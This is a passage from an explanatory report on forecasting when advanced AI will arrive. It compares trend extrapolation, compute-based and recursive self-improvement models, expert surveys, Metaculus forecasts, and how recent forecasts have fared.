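| A two-month lead | 2 months earlier | 2 months earlier | 2 months earlier |
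| A two-year lead | 2 years earlier | 2 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| Progress is 10% faster | 11 months earlier | 1.8 years earlier | 2.7 years earlier |
| Progress is twice as fast | 5 years earlier | 10 years earlier | 15 years earlier |

A permanent speedup of 10% matters more for a twenty-year forecast than a lead of a year and a half. A hidden slowdown could matter just as much. If the rate of progress inside the companies halved, an event expected in ten years would take twenty, and customers would not see the change at first because of the release lag.

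Outsiders would eventually see either change in public models. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. With a release lag of three and a half months, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders would need about half a year. By then, a company progressing twice as fast would have gained only six extra months of progress. Forecasters who corrected their growth rate at that point would lose little accuracy, but their older forecasts for 2046 would be off by ten years. The method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration.

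A recent investigation at Anthropic shows how much the growth rate can depend on unreleased models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, which included scores for three internal models better than any public one. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to R&D feedback.

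In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress, though he considers that reading untenable once the internal models are included. The difference matters for a long-range forecast because a single jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, as a fixed lead would, while a higher rate brings more distant dates forward by more.

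If the new rate lasted, an event that the old trend put 20 years away would arrive in 10. At the ends of METR's range, it would arrive in about 15 years or less than 7. But one year of faster progress is weak evidence about the next 20, particularly if money and power become scarce around 2030. The finding also concerns one company and tasks that are easy to measure, so it does not resolve Naam's objection. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing.

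## Models built on computing power and economic growth

METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speedup to R&D feedback, but extending a trend line cannot show whether such feedback will strengthen or die out. Some forecasters therefore model the causes of AI progress. They estimate how much computing power, money and research effort will be available each year, then use these estimates to predict when AI will reach a given level. Their median dates range from 2028 to beyond 2100, partly because they are forecasting different events.

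### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI explains that her method treats computing power as a key bottleneck, which replaces a vague question about intelligence with one about a measurable quantity.

Cotra first estimated how much compute transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms. One of her comparisons was with the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years. At very roughly 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds, that comes to about 10^24 operations. Grok 3's training used 400 times as much. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations.

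She gave most weight to figures in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The compute required depends on how long the network must work on a task before it gets feedback. Training on tasks that last a month takes roughly 100,000 times as much compute as training on tasks that last ten seconds. She also gave a 10% chance that all her estimates were too low.

Cotra projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when somebody could pay for a given amount of computing power. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

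This date depends most on the compute requirement. Her method gives 2043 if the requirement is 10^33 operations, 2050 if it is 10^36 and 2062 if it is 10^39 (Davidson 2023, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). The last thousandfold increase adds 12 years because spending on the largest training run grows by only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. After that, progress comes mainly from chips and algorithms, each of which doubles in efficiency every two and a half years.

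In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she now thought it would quickly follow once AI was good enough to automate AI research.

Critics doubt that the compute an AI system needs can be estimated from the brain's operations. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits on the date of transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, puts forecasting tournament participants' estimates of chip prices, spending and other inputs into Cotra's model. The participants themselves predicted a later date for transformative AI than the model produced, so they presumably expected obstacles other than compute.

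### Semi-informative priors

A forecaster can also ignore almost everything about how AI works and use only the record of past attempts. Davidson (2021) did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at the same cost or less.

In the simplest version, every year since the field began in 1956 counts as one failed attempt. The forecaster chooses *p*, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate a little after each failure. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is:

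*m* ÷ (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Davidson's central value for *p* is 1 in 300. From 1956 to 2020, 64 years passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. The same rule applied at the end of 2026 would give a 6% chance of AGI by 2050.

Davidson also tried measuring attempts in researchers' working years or in compute. Both have grown quickly, so each recent year counts as many attempts, which raises the probability. Combining the versions, he estimated an 8% probability by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, so his median date is after 2100.

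The choice of *p* matters most. In the simplest version, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the chance by 2036 from 1.5% to 9%, and no observation determines which value is right. The method also leaves out how good AI has become, so it is most useful as a starting point for someone who then considers that evidence.

### Letting AI do some of the research

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research before it becomes transformative. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes it. That model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. An algorithm that halves the compute needed therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

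In his best-guess case, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, once effective compute reaches 10^32 operations in 2020 terms, and all of them at 10^36. Between those points, AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms. If it does half the tasks in a project, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. Output could rise up to eightfold if abundant AI work on some tasks partly made up for scarce human work on others. In the best-guess case, AI takes five years to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, compared with 12 years if it didn't speed up this research.

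Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. In the median simulation, AI could do all cognitive tasks by 2043, ten years earlier than in his version of Cotra's model. A fifth of the simulations reached that point by 2033, while another fifth had not reached it by 2070. The date again depends heavily on the compute requirement. Lowering the median requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward to 2034.

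However, feedback makes the date less sensitive to this requirement. Davidson's model gives 2038, 2044 and 2050 for the same three requirements that gave 2043, 2050 and 2062 in Cotra's. If AGI is very hard to train, weaker systems have more time to speed up the research before anyone trains it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a similar model of AI development with a model of the whole economy. In GATE, investment depends on expected returns, and expanding quickly is expensive, whereas Davidson assumed that investment would grow faster once people noticed AI's potential. GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

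The AI Futures Project also updated Davidson's model with recent data, which moved its medians to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A rough calculation shows why. The largest training run today may use 4.5 × 10^27 operations. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that run is equivalent to about 3 × 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches Davidson's 10^36 around the end of 2031.

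At that pace, a thousandfold error in the requirement would move the date by less than three years. The same should be roughly true of GATE, which also bases its requirement on the biological anchors. The error would matter much more if the limits on money and power slowed compute growth around 2030.

### When feedback sustains itself

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the amount of research it does each month. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling of efficiency needs more research than the last. Progress speeds up if each doubling of total research effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, and slows down if it produces less than one.

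Davidson estimates the yield at 1.25, using data he considers very uncertain. At that yield, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/1.25) = 1.74 times as much research as the one before. AI does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87 times as long. At a yield of 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

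| Yield | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 57 months | 25 years |

In the first case, the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years, so some limit it leaves out must take effect before then. In the last case, efficiency still improves a thousandfold in 25 years, so even if the feedback fades, AI in 2050 need not resemble today's.

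### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project starts from METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. It extends the trend in those horizons to a level at which AI could do all of a company's coding, then adjusts for slower compute growth and for AI's own contribution to research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone, the *automated coder*, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

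The model's next stage concerns *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends when AI matches the best human researcher. The last stage runs from there to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

With the median settings, feedback from research taste alone fades, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, though, each doubling takes less time than the last. A growing number of chips can also keep progress going when feedback alone would not.

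In December 2025, using the settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. Lifland set his own median later, at mid-2032, to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He gave a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. By April 2026, faster progress had brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project published further estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up its users' work.

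Changes to the model have affected its forecasts as much as new evidence has. The December version put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model for the AI 2027 scenario. The largest reason was that the earlier model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, partly because it left out diminishing returns.

The most influential assumption is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing this assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo prefers to assume that doublings get easier, because AI that outperforms humans on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. When he assumed steady exponential growth, the predicted date became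 five years later, 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, even steady growth gave 2030.

METR's simpler model has eight settings, compared with the other model's 33, and does not use time horizons. It assumes that AI never does quite all the research and that people remain the bottleneck in the rest. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, and if it does 99%, they can put in 100 times as much. Research speeds up far less, because extra labour brings diminishing returns and experiments also need compute. With METR's settings, 100 times as much labour on the same chips makes research at most about five times as fast. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032.

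The date in METR's model depends most on two settings. It moves to about 2034 if returns to research diminish strongly, and to 2036 if AI must become about 37 times as efficient to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 73%. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the model in about 15 hours, concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But METR's model and the AI Futures model share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa's model also can't be tested on the years before 2025, because AI did so little of the research then.

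### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by multiplying three quantities. The first is the yield of research, which they put at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the increase in a model's ECI score from better algorithms. They estimate that tripling effective compute adds about 7 points. The third is the increase in research productivity from each additional ECI point.

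Feedback sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With their values for the first two quantities, this requires each ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain per point appears to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on engineers' productivity when Anthropic released it in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive with AI, as they reported in 2026, each point has added about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

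The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the 9% figure is an average over a period that began when AI helped very little, so AI's recent contribution may be larger. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out that the feedback will soon become self-sustaining.

Feedback can speed up progress considerably even below the threshold. At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another 56% as large. The total, 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² and so on, is about 2.3 times the original improvement. This is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI has been improving twice as fast since October 2025, though the match may be a coincidence because the inputs are so uncertain. If the effect per point stopped growing, progress would settle at the higher speed rather than keep accelerating.

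Developers' other measurements from 2026 also suggest that AI has become more useful in research. When Anthropic compared choices that Claude and human researchers made in AI projects, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth shows how much OpenAI values the help, but not how much the help speeds up its research. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they still fail most of the complex debugging problems.

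Outsiders lack most of the data needed to settle whether feedback is near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and little on the compute used to train models since 2024. Company staff may therefore be better able to judge this than any outside modeller. Kokotajlo said in December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates.

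*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. A company must train and test a better model before using it for research, so each round of improvement could take months even if feedback passed the threshold.

### Objections and replies

A shortage of compute for experiments may limit AI research more than a shortage of researchers does. In 2024 OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for compute. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but their results are inconclusive.

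The AI Futures Project replies that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. Davidson accepts that experiments might slow the feedback, but still expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence. METR models research as a combination of labour and compute. The relative importance of the two barely changes the date the model predicts because both grow quickly, but this holds only while compute keeps growing.

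A related problem is that many algorithmic improvements have their full effect only in very large training runs. If compute stopped growing, new improvements of this kind might achieve little. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found mostly such improvements because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed amount of compute, developers might look for different ones.

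AI may also improve only the parts of its own development that are easy to check. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts likely, and expect progress to accelerate in programming and mathematics before it does in work that is harder to measure.

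The need for physical work slows AI's effect on the rest of the economy. Davidson's model reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without additional equipment would increase economic output only about sixfold. His 2043 date covers cognitive tasks, including the thinking a plumber does, but not physical tasks such as fitting pipes.

Slow adoption also weakens another kind of feedback, in which AI makes the economy grow and the growth pays for more chips. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. This feedback is already strong for AI companies, because better models bring in revenue and investment. The AI Futures Project calculated that if these companies' revenue kept growing about fourfold a year from $20 billion, it would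 reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The group acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off, but still gives this extrapolation some weight.

Governments and local opposition could delay all these dates. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after local protests. Davidson's forecasts leave out any unusually large effort to slow AI down. He expects ordinary delays to be shorter in AI research than elsewhere, because companies can use AI internally without having to satisfy customers or as many regulators. That is a good reply to worries about slow adoption, but a law limiting internal use or new data centres could still delay AI research.

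### How far ahead the models reach

The table compares the central dates and the assumption that matters most in each model.

| Model | Event | Median | Most influential assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI becomes affordable | 2052 | Compute requirement | 12 years later if it is 10^39 instead of 10^36 |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | After 2100 | Chance of success in the first year | From 1.5% to 9% by 2036 |
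| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2043 | Compute requirement | 10 years earlier if it is 100,000 times lower |
| *GATE* | AGI | 2034 | Probably the compute requirement | About 3 years for a thousandfold error, at recent growth |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's view | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Whether horizon doublings get easier | From 2028 to 2049 |
| METR | AI does 99% of AI research | 2032 | Diminishing returns and speed of automation | To 2034 or 2036 |

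Cotra's model and both of Davidson's give probabilities for 2040, 2050 and later. In Davidson's 2023 simulations, AI has just under a 50% chance of doing all cognitive tasks by 2040. METR's results stop around 2035. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration but no date.

The AI Futures model can run into the 2050s and beyond, but its results for those later years come only from simulations in which progress is slow. In the faster simulations, AI reaches superintelligence long before 2050, and the model cannot predict what happens after that. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, so nearly all of his forecast for that year falls outside what the model covers.

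The group also doubts that its main trend will last that long. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. METR's time horizons start in 2019, so by that rule they support forecasts to about 2033.

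## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys of experts can cover longer periods than most of these models, because a respondent can name a date for any event without a theory of how AI progresses. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

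The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. The table combines the answers to this question and a similar one about occupations.

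| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Grace (2022) noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37, but six of those eight years were just the time between surveys. The date then moved 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the 2024 answers. AI Impacts drew largely new samples each time, so some of the movement may come from differences in who replied.

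Forecasts of a date in the 2040s are not new. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey whose first results appeared in 2014, reported a median estimate of an even chance around 2040–2050.

AI Impacts published its survey answers from December 2024 only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Since December 2024, the best public ECI score has risen by about 32 points, roughly four times the difference between o1 and GPT-5. The newest survey in the series therefore shows what researchers thought before most of the progress that today's forecasters can see.

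### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, respondents put the date when machines can do every occupation 69 years after HLMI, though the table's two columns of dates should be nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should also be able to do every occupation.

AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different respondents, so few people can have noticed the conflict. The random assignment also means that the gap comes from the questions and not from one group being more optimistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the 2023 survey, says the explanation is unknown but notes that the questions differ in more than the key word. Respondents considered several particular jobs before the question about all occupations, and only the HLMI question told them to assume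 that science would continue without major disruption.

Thinking about a surgeon or a lorry driver may remind respondents of practical obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the gap between the two forecasts, because both questions ask what machines could do. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents really expect two generations to pass between machines beating humans at everything, including AI research, and machines being able to do every job. He suspects that they had not thought about it very hard.

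A reader who thinks both questions describe the same event should use both sets of answers, although newspapers usually quote only the HLMI date. Respondents asked about HLMI gave a 50% chance by 2047. The others gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so their figure for 2047 must lie between 10% and 50%. Averaging the two groups gives a chance of between 30% and 50% by 2047. The gap between the two groups' 50% dates has since narrowed to 56 years in the 2024 survey, but it is still more than ten times the latest change in the HLMI date.

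### How many answers become one date

Each respondent in the 2023 survey supplied three points on a probability curve for HLMI. Some named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, and people who get the question in this form tend to give later dates. The analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averaged the curves of 1,714 respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

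Most researchers can think HLMI by 2047 is more likely than not even when the average forecast is 50%. If three researchers put the chance at 80%, 60% and 10%, the average is 50%, but two of the three put it above 50%.

When a respondent's three answers all fall below 50%, the estimated date of a 50% chance depends on the choice of curve. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. A simple gamma curve through these points reaches 50% after about 68 years. Gamma curves always rise towards 100%, so the method assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. A curve that levels off at 60% allows for the chance that it never will. This curve passes within two percentage points of all three answers and reaches 50% after about 82 years. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents a report by Tom Adamczewski that revisits choices of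 this kind. He also published the code so that others can change the assumptions and see how far the date moves.

A single date also hides how much experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and the other half from the uncertainty each person expressed. If all the experts agreed on a central estimate but remained as unsure as before, the spread of the combined forecast would shrink by only about 30%.

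Experts disagreed widely even on a fairly well-defined question. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematics question with a million-dollar prize. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

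### Who replies and who gets an invitation

Low response rates can bias survey results. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who worry little about AI had not bothered to open the survey. The effect could be large, because about nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. If they would on average have given HLMI a 30% chance by 2042, compared with the 50% that respondents gave, the figure for everyone invited would be 32%.

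AI Impacts checked for this problem. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. AI Impacts writes in its *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. The check is reassuring about the characteristics it covers, but it cannot compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

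Whom a survey invites could bias its results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who work in a field may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio notes that staff at the top AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies publish less than they used to. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, so adding more company staff would probably make the forecast dates earlier.

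Those missing staff can also use non-public models, but their private information probably explains little of the difference in dates. Shlegeris estimated that working inside a company gives about two and a half months of foresight, while experts' answers differ by decades. Company researchers may instead interpret the same evidence differently, or be more inclined to believe in the work they have chosen.

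### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes in their answers easier to interpret. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026.

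To count as AGI in the panel's question, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system that a company or government kept for itself would not count. The panel is therefore forecasting the public frontier, and a lead in non-public AI would bring the AGI date forward only once somebody sold the system.

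The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who also gave an 80% chance. It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100:

chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

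The same multiplication converts the experts' other dates.

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that in about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance is 40% by 2047. These results are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. If the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest, the average overall probability for 2050 could be higher than 40%.

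AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, about 15 years before the panel's overall median for AGI, even though they answered 16 months earlier, when AI was much weaker. The panel's AGI should arrive before HLMI because it needs no body and may cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Waiting for a commercial release and for most of the panel to agree might add a few years to the panel's date. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in respondents and wording.

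The panel's questions often ask members to predict what the panel will say, which readers can confuse with what will happen. The Institute first reported a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that it corrected this wording after critics objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to events. An expert who was certain the scenario would not happen could still give that answer if they expected a minority of the panel to disagree. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the chance that a majority will agree.

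The panel follows individuals, so researchers can also use it to track how people change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the second round, experts on average gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or higher.

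### Metaculus and the choice of definition

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it at any time. The site combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so its predicted dates change between expert surveys. In its question about the first "general" AI system, a system must, among other things, pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier criteria, with no physical task.

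Metaculus's median forecast for when the first general AI will be devised has moved both later and earlier. It was April 2030 in an older copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with 1,499 forecasters. By late October 2025 it was June 2033, with the middle half of the distribution running from October 2028 to June 2045. Copies kept by Longterm Wiki show April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and, 17 days later, September 2032. On 26 July, Metaculus's list of questions gave October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters.

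The forecast for the easier event has also moved later. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was once December 2026, and in the July list it was August 2028. The delay is surprising because models improved quickly over this period. Some forecasters may have decided that a system would take longer to meet every written condition at once, or forecasters who joined later may have been more cautious. The medians alone do not distinguish these explanations.

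Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, describing AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would by about 2031, while the LEAP experts' overall chance of AGI by then would be below 20%. The poll was small and reached different people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the definition as well as the random assignment in the AI Impacts survey. Still, the year by which half of experts expect AGI means little without the definition they used.

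### How recent forecasts have fared

Most AI forecasts whose dates have already passed predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

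The 2026 panel's forecast proved too slow within weeks. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the rise the experts had expected by December had already occurred. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, which makes this a small example of forecasters starting from a public measurement that lagged behind existing AI.

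The Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

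However, researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 2016 AI Impacts respondents on 32 milestones and judged their overall pace "just right", though it notes that it is hard to say exactly when AI first reached a milestone. Recent scorecards also depend heavily on benchmarks, which may be a poor guide to AI's progress in ordinary jobs.

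### What short-term accuracy implies for 2050

A forecaster might expect AGI in 24 years because she thinks time horizons will double once a year. If they turn out to double every seven months, and the same error applies to all the remaining progress, her 24 years should become 14. This correction works for forecasts that extend a trend, but not for those that depend mainly on physical constraints or on abilities that benchmarks measure badly.

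The panel's answers suggest that many experts are in the second group. They expected METR's 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours during 2026, doubling about every seven months. But their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Since going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter doublings, that date implies a slowdown to about one doubling every three years. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies one every 15 to 20 months.

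The three-hour result arrived early, so the experts were wrong about the first part of this forecast, but that does not yet test the slowdown they predicted. The date when the horizon reaches eight hours will be a better test. Starting from METR's May figure, it would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, and by autumn 2027 even if it doubled only once a year. If it follows either schedule, the experts' reasons for expecting a slowdown will look weaker, and so will any later dates that depend on them.

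In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They did so in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as before. The LEAP members had given their answers months before that estimate.

Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they could, they would revise it now. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier all three times it changed, which could mean that researchers react too slowly to new evidence. But if each change had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The Metaculus medians moved later during part of the same decade.

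## Scenarios for 2040 and 2050 and their assumptions

A scenario describes one way the future could go, usually as a story in which each event leads to the next. Unlike survey answers, which give dates and probabilities, a scenario may have no probability at all. Someone can describe a 2050 in which AI does most office work without claiming that this is likely. Governments use scenarios to test plans. A finance ministry might ask whether its pension system would survive each of five imagined futures, without deciding which is most probable.

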